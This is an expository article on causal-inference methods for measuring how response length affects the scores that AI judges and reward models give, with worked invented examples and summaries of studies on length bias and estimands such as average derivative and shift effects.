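# Measuring the effect of response length as a continuous treatment in AI judges and reward models

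## Response length and the scores given by AI judges

Developers of language models often use other models to grade their output. One kind of grader, the AI judge, is a language model prompted to score a response or choose the better of two. Another, the reward model, is trained on records of people's preferences to give any response a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train further models or to pick the best of several drafts. Both kinds of grader often score longer responses higher. How much higher, and whether length itself is responsible, depends on how one defines "the effect of length", because length varies by degree and other features of a response usually change with it.

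In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) finetuned (further trained) six language models on medical questions and answers, and compared each with the base model it started from. For each of 516 short hypothetical patient cases, an AI judge, Gemma-4-31B, read the two models' answers and chose one or declared a tie. The judge saw the answers in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties counting half. The finetuned Apertus-8B had a win rate of 75.3% against its base, but it typically wrote 2.4 times as many words. On the questions where the two answers had similar word counts (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25), its win rate was only 59.5%. With the same restriction, the win rate fell from 82.3% to 74.0% for OLMo-2-32B, and from 59.0% to 45.5% for EuroLLM-22B, which means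 the finetuned EuroLLM-22B lost to its base more often than it won.

The drop could have several causes. The most obvious is that the judge rewards length, and matching on length removes an unearned bonus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that these three results partly reflect length, and they may well be right. But the longer answers may also score higher because they contain more information. On HealthBench, a second test in which an AI judge checks answers against criteria written by physicians, all three finetuned models gained heavily in completeness, and an answer that mentions one more diagnosis is longer because of the diagnosis. The matched questions are also an odd sample, because they are the few on which a model that usually writes more than twice as much as its base happened not to, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the rest.

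The drops could also be due to chance, since the matched sets have only 42, 50 and 44 questions. The 95% interval for Apertus-8B runs from 46.4% to 73.8%, and the intervals for the other two models include their win rates on all questions. Under a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, win rates fell by similar amounts for Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-32B but rose slightly for EuroLLM-22B, from 49.8% to 52.3%. Under the first judge, win rates hardly dropped for Apertus-70B (89.1% to 85.8%) and Gemma-3-27B (73.1% to 69.8%), whose finetuned versions typically write 20% and 27% more than their bases. This pattern fits a length bonus about as well as it fits the other explanations.

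### Scores, verdicts and win rates

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a mark for the one that people preferred. They need a rule that connects two scores to one choice, and the usual rule is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a hidden strength, and the preferences we observe are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins is

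$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Training adjusts the reward model so that this probability is high for the responses people preferred. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every score does not change it, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

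A response that scores the same as its rival has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. If some added length always raises a response's score by 1, it raises the chance of winning by 23 percentage points when the responses were tied, but by only 3 percentage points when the response was already 3 ahead. An estimate of length's effect on the score therefore cannot be converted into its effect on the win rate, or the reverse, without knowing how close the scores were.

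When an AI judge names a winner without showing a score, analysts can still fit the logistic model to its verdicts and include the length difference as a term. The length-controlled win rate is based on this idea.

### One response and its longer version

Suppose a reward model gives a 200-token answer a score of 1.2 and would give 1.5 to a 400-token version with the same facts, tone and layout. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes.) In the terms of causal inference, length is the treatment, the score is the outcome, and 1.2 and 1.5 are potential outcomes, the scores that this response would get at each length. The effect of doubling this response's length is the difference, 0.3. Averaging such differences over many responses gives an average effect, and averaging the scores at every length gives a dose-response curve.

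The data contain only one of the two versions of the response. In medicine, the missing outcome cannot be observed, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A reward model can score any text, so here someone can write the missing 400-token version, but they have to decide what counts as the same answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute on a reward model through pairs of responses that are identical except for that attribute. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) draws a related distinction for texts in general, between changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed and changing a label, which may change other attributes too. The two differ because a reader perceives all the attributes from the same words.

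Without a longer version of the same response, one might compare the long responses in a dataset with the short ones, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method. This comparison is confounded when something else, such as quality, correlates with length and also changes the score. As an invented example, suppose a reward model adds 1 for a worked example and subtracts 0.3 for being long, and that 80% of the long responses contain a worked example but only 20% of the short ones do. The long responses average 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the short ones average 0.2. Length and score correlate positively, yet making any of the short responses long, without changing anything else, would lower its score by 0.3. If the shares were 65% and 35% instead, both groups would average 0.35 and the correlation would vanish, but the effect of length would still be −0.3. Collecting more data of the same kind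 would not correct the estimate in either case.

Researchers first documented the length pattern in reward models as a correlation. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted reward against the logarithm of length for 4,000 outputs and found a strong association. They described length as the confounder because they wanted to measure quality, whereas quality is the confounder when measuring the effect of length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, reported average correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on three datasets, computed among eight responses to the same prompt. They also sorted outputs from before and after training against the reward model into length buckets 20 tokens wide. On two of the datasets, most of the gain in reward came from a shift to longer buckets, with little improvement within each bucket.

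Comparing responses to one prompt removes differences between prompts, but not differences in quality between the eight responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation between length and score reflects real differences in informativeness. Reward models also differ in whether they favour longer responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using concise and wordy versions of correct answers. An older model rewarded wordiness, while several newer ones penalised it.

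Studies of AI judges still often report a correlation, or something close to it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The researchers then made each model redraft its summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary won only about 57%. They take this as a sign that most of the length preference has gone.

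Redrafting the summaries to similar lengths may have reduced the effect of length on the judge's verdicts, but the longer summary's share of wins could also fall if the judge were indifferent to length. Suppose the model that writes the best summaries also writes the longest. Before the redrafting, the longer summary usually comes from the better writer and wins for that reason. Afterwards, the summaries are nearly the same length, the slightly longer one could come from any model, and its share of wins moves towards 50%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the wordier models lost wins when they wrote less. The correlation between length gap and verdict doesn't settle the question either. It fell only from about 0.25 to 0.16, while the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. Because a correlation coefficient has no units,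 it doesn't measure how much an extra word affects the verdict.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation. It defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer responses regardless of content, but measures it as the correlation between the length difference and the verdict, which does not hold content fixed. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired responses, none of the 21 judges exceeded 0.011. Two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, were also used in the summary study, where the association was clear for every judge. So the correlation depends on the set of responses as well as the judge. A judge could also penalise length and still show a correlation near zero if the longer responses had better content, as in the invented example. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of length by using expanded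 versions of responses. Three of its judges favoured the longer version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

### Characters, words and tokens

The studies measure length in different units. Zarei and colleagues count words, Singhal and colleagues count tokens, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses characters. No fixed rate converts one unit into another, because long technical terms, computer code and list markers all change the number of characters or tokens per word, and different models divide text into tokens differently. The choice of unit can therefore change the measured difference in length between two models. In the medical evaluation, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared their finetuned Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a specialist medical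 model. The finetuned model's answers were 1% longer on average in characters (5,533 against 5,478) but nearly 8% longer in tokens (1,334 against 1,240). Compared question by question, they were typically 11% longer in tokens.

A larger choice is whether to add to the length or multiply it. The table gives the resulting length, in tokens, for three instructions that might each count as "make it longer".

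| Present length | 50 tokens more | 10% longer | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 200 | 250 | 220 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Adding 50 tokens doubles a 50-token response, while doubling a 1,000-token response adds twenty times as many tokens. A study that reports a slope therefore has to choose whether to measure added length in tokens or in proportion to the starting length. If the score rises by $c$ per token, 50 more tokens add $50c$ at any starting length, and doubling a response of $L$ tokens adds $cL$. If the score rises by $b$ per unit of the natural logarithm of length, a doubling adds $b\ln 2$, about $0.69b$, at any starting length. Fifty more tokens then add $0.69b$ to a 50-token response and only $0.05b$ to a 1,000-token one. The two rules can give similar results over a narrow range of lengths and differ outside it. *Reward Bias Substitution*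 cites a finding that the score of an uncorrected reward model flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, which a constant gain per token would not capture.

The scale used for length also affects how many points a correction subtracts. For HealthBench, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied an existing adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Finetuning lengthened the average Apertus-70B answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and the average Apertus-8B answer from 1,644 to 5,023. This per-character adjustment subtracts about 1.9 times as many points for the smaller model's added length as for the larger model's. An adjustment per doubling of length would subtract about 2.5 times as many. Which adjustment is correct depends on how the judge's score responds to length.

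Some studies label each response "long" or "short" instead of treating length as continuous. Reber and colleagues treat attributes as present or absent for simplicity, which is adequate for many attributes but discards considerable information about length. With a cut at 200 tokens, responses of 199 and 201 tokens are treated as opposites, while responses of 201 and 900 tokens are treated as alike. The comparison can still be interpreted, as Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2024) show for continuous treatments in general in *Bridging Binarization*. With proper adjustment for confounding, it compares a policy that moves every response above the cut with one that moves every response below it. Under both policies, the lengths on each side of the cut keep the relative frequencies they have in the data.

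When responses are classed only as short or long, the estimated effect of being long depends on which lengths the data contain. Suppose a judge's average score, with everything else held fixed, is 1 at 100 tokens, 2 at 300 and 0 at 900, and suppose all the short responses have 100 tokens. If the long ones all have 300 tokens, the effect is +1. If they all have 900, it is −1. If they are split evenly between 300 and 900, it is zero, even though the judge's score changes a great deal with length.

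## The quantities that can be called the effect of length

In an invented example, a reward model's score rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens, stays flat from 100 to 300, and falls by 0.0005 per token after that. Four responses to four different prompts have 50, 80, 150 and 400 tokens, and only their length affects their scores.

| Length | Score | Slope at that length | Score at twice the length | Gain from doubling |
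|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.95 | −0.0005 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| **Average: 170** | 0.8125 | 0.004875 | 0.9375 | 0.125 |

An analyst who knew the whole curve, with no confounding or noise, could still correctly report the effect of length as 0.0049 per token, 0.0009 per token, 0.125 or 0.325. Each figure is the value of a different estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the method it uses.

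### Setting every response to one length

Let $A$ be a response's actual length in tokens, $Y(a)$ the score it would get at $a$ tokens, and $E$ the average over responses. The dose-response curve plots $E[Y(a)]$, the average score if every response were $a$ tokens long, against $a$. Here all four responses follow the same curve, so the average is that curve: 0.5 at 50 tokens, 1 from 100 to 300, and 0.95 at 400.

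A contrast, $E[Y(a')]-E[Y(a)]$, is the difference between two points on the curve. It is 0.45 from 50 tokens to 400, zero from 100 to 300, and −0.05 from 300 to 400, so a contrast means little without its two lengths. Dividing 0.45 by the 350 tokens between 50 and 400 gives 0.0013 per token, but the curve doesn't have that slope anywhere.

Bong and Lee (2023), in *Local Causal Effects with Continuous Exposures*, propose the derivative of the curve at a single dose, $\frac{d}{da}E[Y(a)]$, for cases where the effect of a small change near that dose matters more than the average outcome there. For length, it is the gain per added token when all responses are set to $a$ tokens and then made slightly longer. It is 0.01 at 50 tokens and zero at 170 tokens, the average length of the four responses, although only one of the four is on the flat part of the curve.

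### Starting from each response's own length

A developer who wants slightly longer answers does not first bring them all to 170 tokens. The average derivative effect starts from the lengths as they are:

$$E[Y'(A)] = \lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{E[Y(A+\delta)-Y(A)]}{\delta}.$$

*Incremental Causal Effects* (Rothenhäusler and Yu, 2019) motivates the incremental effect with small changes applied to everyone, such as a slight tax increase for a whole population or slightly higher pay for all of a ride-sharing company's drivers. In the example, the four slopes are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and −0.0005. Their average is 0.004875, or about 0.0049 per token, and it is positive because of the two short responses.

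The average derivative effect can differ from the average slope of the dose-response curve when length affects the scores of different responses differently. For example, half the questions in a dataset might be factual, with 50-token answers whose score would stay flat up to 100 tokens and then fall by 0.002 per token. The other half might be essay questions, with 400-token answers whose score would rise by 0.002 per token up to 500 tokens. Lengthening the answers slightly would add nothing to the factual scores and 0.002 per token to the essay scores, so the average derivative effect is 0.001. The dose-response curve has a slope of 0.001 at 50 tokens and zero at 400, which averages 0.0005. The slope at 400 is zero because the curve averages over both kinds of question at every length, so the essays' rising scores are cancelled by the falling scores of 400-token factual answers, even though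 the data contain no such answers.

An average derivative near zero can hide large effects. Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, warns that positive and negative slopes may cancel when the effect changes direction. On the invented curve, the rise is 20 times as steep as the fall, so the average derivative for one 50-token response and twenty 400-token responses is zero, which means that making every response slightly longer would not change the average score. Yet adding 50 tokens to the short response would raise its score by 0.5, and cutting 100 tokens from any of the long ones would raise its score by 0.05.

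A shift effect is the effect of a stated change in length rather than a vanishingly small one. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "modified treatment policy" for a rule that assigns each unit a new dose based on the dose it had. Its examples include taking 15 minutes off every operation that lasts more than an hour and doubling the number of street lights on roads that have few. The effect of adding $\delta$ tokens to every response is $E[Y(A+\delta)-Y(A)]$, and the effect of multiplying every length by $\kappa$ is $E[Y(\kappa A)-Y(A)]$.

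Adding 10 tokens to each of the four responses raises the average score by 0.049, which is exactly ten times the average derivative effect, because no response crosses a bend in the curve. Adding 50 tokens raises it by 0.169, less than the 0.244 predicted from the average derivative. Adding 1,000 tokens lowers it by 0.25, although the predicted change is a gain of 4.9. The effect changes from positive to negative at 505 added tokens, so a large addition can lower the average score even when the average derivative is positive.

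Doubling adds 170 tokens on average. Multiplying 170 by the average slope, 0.004875, gives 0.83, but the true average gain is 0.125. Most of the gap arises because using averages ignores that responses with different slopes grow by different amounts. The longest response, whose slope is negative, receives 400 of the 680 new tokens. Multiplying each response's own slope by its own increase gives 0.5, 0.8, 0 and −0.2, which average 0.275. The rest of the gap comes from the bend at 100 tokens. The 80-token response would gain 0.8 if its slope stayed the same, but the curve flattens after 20 more tokens, so it gains only 0.2. This difference of 0.6 lowers the average across the four responses by 0.15, to 0.125.

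The 0.275 equals $E[A\,Y'(A)]$, the average derivative for a proportional change in length. Multiplying it by 0.1 correctly gives the gain from making every response 10% longer, which is 0.0275. An analyst who expects to change lengths in proportion should estimate this quantity instead of the effect per token, although it overstates the gain from doubling every length by more than a factor of two.

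### What a regression slope averages

Many analysts would start by fitting a straight line to the scores and lengths. For the four responses, the products of the deviations from the average length and the average score sum to 66.5, and the squared deviations in length sum to 75,800. The least-squares slope is therefore 66.5/75,800 = 0.00088 per token, less than a fifth of the average derivative effect for the same curve and the same responses.

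The two figures weight the parts of the curve differently. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, builds on a theorem that Yitzhaki published in 1996. However curved the relation between length and average score, the slope of the fitted line is a weighted average of the curve's slopes:

$$\beta=\int \frac{d\,E[Y\mid A=t]}{dt}\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad w(t)=\frac{P(A>t)\;E\big[A-E[A]\mid A>t\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

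The weights are never negative and add up to one. They are largest at the average length and fall to zero at the shortest and longest lengths in the data.

The formula comes from building up each score from the shortest length, one token at a time. The slope at 90 tokens contributes to the score of every response longer than 90 tokens and to no others, so its influence on the fitted line depends on how many such responses there are and how far their lengths are above the average.

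In the example, three responses are longer than any given length between 50 and 80 tokens. Their deviations from the average length are −90, −20 and 230, which sum to 120. The sum is 210 between 80 and 150 tokens, and 230 between 150 and 400. Dividing each sum by 75,800 gives the weight per token. Over the whole curve, the rising part receives 10.3% of the weight, the flat part 59.4% and the falling part 30.3%, so the weighted average slope is 0.103 × 0.01 − 0.303 × 0.0005 = 0.00088. The average derivative effect gives each response a quarter of the weight, so the rising part receives half of the total.

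Three quarters of the regression's weight lies between 150 and 400 tokens, where there are no responses, because of the 400-token response. The slope of the line is also a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of responses, with each pair weighted in proportion to the square of its difference in length. Pairs that include the 400-token response carry 95% of the weight. A few very long responses can therefore dominate a regression slope, even if most responses are short and lie on a steep part of the curve.

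*Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2026) shows that when the dose is normally distributed, the weights are equal and the regression slope matches the average derivative effect. Response lengths cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, so an analyst has no reason to expect this match. If the logarithm of length is closer to normal, the slope from a regression on the logarithm will be closer to an average derivative, but that derivative measures the effect of a proportional change in length.

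Most regressions also include control variables, such as the type of prompt. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient on length remains a weighted average of slopes, with no negative weights, provided that the average length is a linear function of the controls. A separate indicator for each type of prompt satisfies this automatically. Each type then counts in proportion to the variance of length within it. Suppose half of the prompts are factual questions whose answers have a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and half are essay questions with a standard deviation of 200. The variances are 400 and 40,000, so the essays get 99% of the weight. A developer who reads the coefficient as the effect of length on a typical prompt would be wrong about half of the prompts. Hines and colleagues also study an alternative that first computes a slope within each type and then averages the slopes, so that each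 type counts according to its share of the data:

$$\psi=E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y\mid X)}{\mathrm{Var}(A\mid X)}\right],$$

where $X$ stands for the controls. It removes the imbalance between types, but within each type the slopes near the average length still get the most weight.

If average length is not linear in the controls, the coefficient is generally no longer an average of slopes. Kunievsky shows that it then shrinks and absorbs part of whatever correlates with the unmodelled variation in length. When length itself has a curved effect, modelling the control's effect on the score correctly is not enough to avoid this. For example, an analyst who controls for a quality rating with a straight line should check that average length, as well as the score, rises linearly with the rating.

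### Splitting the lengths at a threshold

With a cut at 100 tokens, the short responses in the example average 0.65 and the long ones 0.975, a difference of 0.325. With control variables, the general formula is

$$E\big[\,E[Y\mid A>a_0,X]-E[Y\mid A\le a_0,X]\,\big].$$

The difference between short and long responses depends on the length at which they are split. It would be 0.417 with a cut at 60 tokens and 0.183 with a cut at 200. It also does not measure the change in the curve between two lengths. The short responses average 65 tokens and the long ones 275, and the curve rises by 0.35 between those lengths. The difference between the groups is smaller because one of the long responses is on the falling part of the curve.

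Dividing 0.325 by the 210 tokens that separate the two averages gives 0.0015 per token. Hines and colleagues show that this is also a weighted average of slopes. In the example, it gives 16.7% of the weight to the rising part, 59.5% to the flat part and 23.8% to the falling part. It is larger than the regression slope of 0.0009 because it gives more weight to the rising part, so the difference is not evidence of a stronger effect.

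A split compares a policy of only long responses with one of only short ones, but Lee and colleagues point out that usually neither policy describes the present situation. They propose comparing one of them with the responses as they are. In the example, allowing only long responses would raise the average score from 0.8125 to 0.975. This gain of 0.1625 is half the 0.325 difference between the two policies, because half of the responses are already long. A developer considering a minimum length would want the smaller figure, but it predicts the result only if the lengthened responses are distributed between 150 and 400 tokens in the same proportions as the existing long ones, rather than, for example, all stopping just above the minimum.

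### Comparing two models at the same length

Sometimes length is the variable to hold fixed while something else changes, such as the model that wrote the response. Let $Y(1,m)$ be the score of a second model's response at $m$ tokens, and $Y(0,m)$ the score of the first model's response at the same length. The controlled direct effect, in the notation of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), is

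$$CDE(m)=E[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)].$$

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that the controlled direct effect is the same for every value of $m$ in a linear system but generally depends on $m$ in a nonlinear one. Suppose the four responses came from one model, and a second model adds a useful worked step whenever it has room. The second model's responses score the same as the first's up to 100 tokens and 0.3 higher at greater lengths. The controlled direct effect is then zero at 80 tokens and 0.3 at 200, so whether the second model is "no better at equal length" depends on the length.

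The second model might also write twice as much. Its four responses would then have 100, 160, 300 and 800 tokens, and their scores would average 1.1625, which is 0.35 above the first model's average. If each response instead had the length of the first model's response to the same prompt, the average would be 0.9625, which is 0.15 above the first model's. Pearl calls this second difference the natural direct effect, because the fixed variable, here length, keeps the value it would naturally have had under the first model, which can differ from case to case.

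*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict. The paper names methods for controlled direct effects as the inspiration for its length-controlled win rate. However, its target is the win rate a model would have if its outputs were as long as the baseline's, and the baseline's length changes with the prompt, so the target is closer to Pearl's natural direct effect. Either effect compares models and does not measure the gain from making a response longer.

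### What the data must contain

To estimate any of these quantities from existing responses, an analyst first needs a well-defined dose. This means specifying how a response reaches a length such as 400 tokens, for example by adding facts or by repeating itself. If the judge compares two responses, the analyst also needs to specify the other response, because the outcome depends on it.

Another assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among responses with the same measured features $X$, such as the prompt and the model, a response's actual length must be independent of the score it would get at any given length. For a controlled direct effect, the analyst must also rule out confounding of the other cause, here the choice of model.

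For the average derivative effect, Rothenhäusler and Yu show that it is enough for the assumption to hold locally, among units with similar doses. In their example, a doctor treats separate groups of patients differently, so patients with similar doses may be comparable even though patients with very different doses are not. By analogy, a model might write about 80 tokens for easy questions and about 800 for difficult ones, with small variations unrelated to quality. Comparing 80-token responses with 90-token ones would then be fair, but comparing 80-token responses with 800-token ones would mix the effect of length with the effect of difficulty.

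Zhang offers bounds on the average derivative effect for cases where an important feature remains unmeasured even locally. The bounds assume a limit on how much the hidden feature can change the odds of one dose against another, and this limit loosens as the doses move apart. For example, at a setting of 0.01 per token, the feature could change the odds between two lengths 100 tokens apart by a factor of up to 2.7.

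The data must also have support, which statisticians often call positivity, meaning that they contain comparable responses at the lengths in question. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) states this condition for a whole dose-response curve as $f(a\mid x)>0$ for every dose $a$ and every combination of features $x$ that occurs, where $f$ is the density of doses among units with those features. The requirement differs between the estimands. In the table, "comparable" means having the same measured features.

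| Quantity | Formula | Lengths needed among comparable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-response curve | $E[Y(a)]$ for each $a$ | every length on the curve |
| Contrast between two lengths | $E[Y(a')]-E[Y(a)]$ | both $a$ and $a'$ |
| Slope of the curve at one length | $\frac{d}{da}E[Y(a)]$ | lengths close to $a$ |
| Average derivative effect | $E[Y'(A)]$ | lengths close to each response's own |
| Additive shift | $E[Y(A+\delta)-Y(A)]$ | each response's own length plus $\delta$ |
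| Proportional shift | $E[Y(\kappa A)-Y(A)]$ | each response's own length times $\kappa$ |
| Split at a threshold | $E\big[E[Y\mid A>a_0,X]-E[Y\mid A\le a_0,X]\big]$ | some length on each side of $a_0$ |
| Controlled direct effect | $E[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)]$ | length $m$, from both models |

A dataset may contain many 400-token responses but none to questions that take one word to answer. Estimating the dose-response curve at 400 tokens requires responses of that length to those questions too. Estimating the effect of adding 10 tokens requires only that a question with a 5-token answer sometimes gets a 15-token one. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that controlling for more features makes these requirements harder to meet. Each extra feature may remove some confounding, but it also leaves fewer comparable responses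 at any given length.

Because length varies so finely, a finite dataset has gaps almost everywhere, and any estimate has to rely on data from nearby lengths. Ring and Schomaker therefore judge support by how much data lies near each dose that an estimand requires. Their diagnostic measures this before the analyst fits any model.

*Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (Olivas-Martinez, Gilbert and Rotnitzky, 2025) shows that if doses have a minimum and a maximum, the data cannot determine the effect of adding a fixed amount, however small, to every dose, even when the analyst has measured every confounder. Units near the maximum would move past it, where there are no observations to compare them with. The same problem arises with response length when developers cap a model's output.

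They describe two remedies, which are to estimate the shift only for units that have room to move or to taper the shift near the maximum. With a cap of 500 tokens, a shift of 50 and a taper that starts at 400, a 450-token response would get 25 extra tokens and a 490-token response would get 5. If the four responses in the example stand for a large dataset that covers every length from 50 to 400 tokens, adding 50 tokens to all of them gains 0.169, but this includes a move from 400 to 450, outside the data. The first remedy leaves out the 400-token response, which raises the figure to 0.233 because that response was the only one to lose. The second keeps it but gives it no extra tokens, which makes the figure 0.175. All three figures are correct, but they refer to different populations or different changes in length.

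A more radical remedy changes how common each length is without creating new lengths, so no response leaves the range of the data. *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) uses an exponential tilt, which multiplies the density at dose $a$ by $e^{\delta a}$ and rescales the result. If the multiplier doubles with every 100 tokens, the average length in the example rises from 170 to 320 tokens and the average score from 0.81 to 0.92. But the tilt doesn't specify which response becomes longer or by how much, so it is hard to translate into an instruction to a model. Ring and Schomaker similarly consider the version for binary treatments not always easy to interpret.

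Koo and colleagues object that changing the population or the intervention also changes the scientific question, so they keep the original shift and accept a range of answers instead of a single number. Where the shifted doses have adequate support, they estimate the outcome as usual. Elsewhere, they assume that the average outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from the supported region. For response length, if $a^*$ is the supported length nearest to an unsupported length $a$, the average score at $a$ lies within $L\,|a-a^*|$ of the average at $a^*$.

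In the example, with $L=0.01$ per token, the score at 450 tokens lies within 0.5 of the score at 400, so between 0.45 and 1.45. The average gain from adding 50 tokens to every response is then between 0.05 and 0.30, which is a wide range but excludes zero. Doubling the length of every response moves the longest one 400 tokens beyond the data. The average gain is then between −0.825 and 1.175, so it could be positive or negative.

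In simulations with poor support, the confidence intervals of Koo and colleagues contained the true value at least as often as they should, while those of a standard method that assumed adequate support contained it too rarely. In a study of pesticide exposure and high blood pressure, the two methods also led to different conclusions about a reduction in exposure that had little support in the data.

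The width of the range depends on the analyst's choice of $L$. Here $L$ cannot be below 0.01, because the assumption also covers lengths inside the supported region, where the curve rises that steeply. An analyst might reasonably think that scores change more slowly beyond 400 tokens than below 100. Limiting the change beyond 400 tokens to 0.001 per token would narrow the range for doubling to between 0.075 and 0.275. The existing responses provide no evidence for that limit, but someone could write an 800-token version of the longest response and have the reward model score it.

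## What else changes when a response is made longer

The score of that 800-token version may depend on what the writer puts in the extra 400 tokens. Suppose someone asks why bread rises and gets a 15-word answer: "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which gluten traps." Each addition in the table is also 15 words long, so any one of them doubles the answer's length. The scores are invented to show what a reward model might give as the writer keeps adding the same kind of material.

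| Kind of material | First 15 words added | Score at 30 words | At 60 | At 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | This is a great question, and it is one that many home bakers often ask. | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Repetition | In other words, yeast turns the dough's sugar into carbon dioxide, and gluten traps it. | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Explanation | Gluten is a stretchy protein network, so the trapped gas inflates it like tiny balloons. | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
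| New facts | In the oven, the gas expands and lifts the loaf until heat sets the crumb. | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

If the original answer scores 1.0, doubling its length changes the score by −0.1, 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on how it is lengthened. Each row is a different treatment with its own dose-response curve, so the average derivative effect and the effect of any given shift also differ by row. The boundaries between rows are not sharp, because an explanation that mentions that gluten is a protein also adds a new fact for a reader who did not know it.

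Existing responses mix the four kinds, and the mix can change with length. Suppose three quarters of the 60-word answers reached that length through new facts and one quarter through filler, while the 120-word answers are split evenly. The 60-word answers then average 1.65 and the 120-word answers 1.10, so the score seems to fall steeply with length. If the 120-word answers had the same mix as the 60-word answers, they would also average 1.65, so the whole decline comes from their larger share of filler.

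### Versions of a treatment

Statisticians call the missing condition consistency. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that in medicine, a treatment must have one well-defined meaning, or else the study compares different treatments under the same label. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes the result of violating this condition as instability, because a person no longer has a unique potential outcome under each exposure. The bread answer has four potential scores at 30 words, so "its score at 30 words" is not a single number. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* does allow an exposure to vary in form, as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to its effect. Two filler sentences that each lower the answer's score by 0.1 can therefore count as one treatment, but filler and new facts cannot, because they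 affect the score differently.

Epidemiologists have had this argument about body weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's point that lowering the weight of obese people may affect mortality differently depending on whether they exercise or have liposuction. On their view, a causal claim about obesity means little unless it specifies the intervention. The paper objects that this rule would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully.

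That objection is weaker for response length, because a researcher can lengthen an answer in a stated way and have it scored, whereas nobody can directly assign a body weight. The vaguer question is still useful to a developer who plans to tell a model to write more and will accept whatever it adds, since that developer wants the effect of the model's own mix of additions. The answer then applies only to that model and that instruction, because another model may pad where this one adds facts.

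One could avoid hidden versions by making the entire text the treatment. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) require a numerical representation in which each value corresponds to exactly one text. But almost no exact text occurs twice, which leaves nothing to compare it with, and few people would want to give every prompt the same answer. They therefore estimate the effect of a feature of the text by giving more weight to texts that display it. If the feature were length, the estimate would depend on the mix of filler and facts in the long texts.

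### Length as a nuisance, length as a carrier of information

Researchers who study length bias use two causal accounts. In the first, content and length affect the score separately, so a good correction removes the influence of length entirely. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this view and treats length as a nuisance. Annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the association. In the second account, length affects the score largely because a longer response has room for more information, so removing the whole effect also removes credit for that information.

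There is some evidence that correcting a reward model for length can make it less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections, one that balances lengths in the training data and one that gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both reduced the correlation between length and reward. They also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy at predicting preferences, and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

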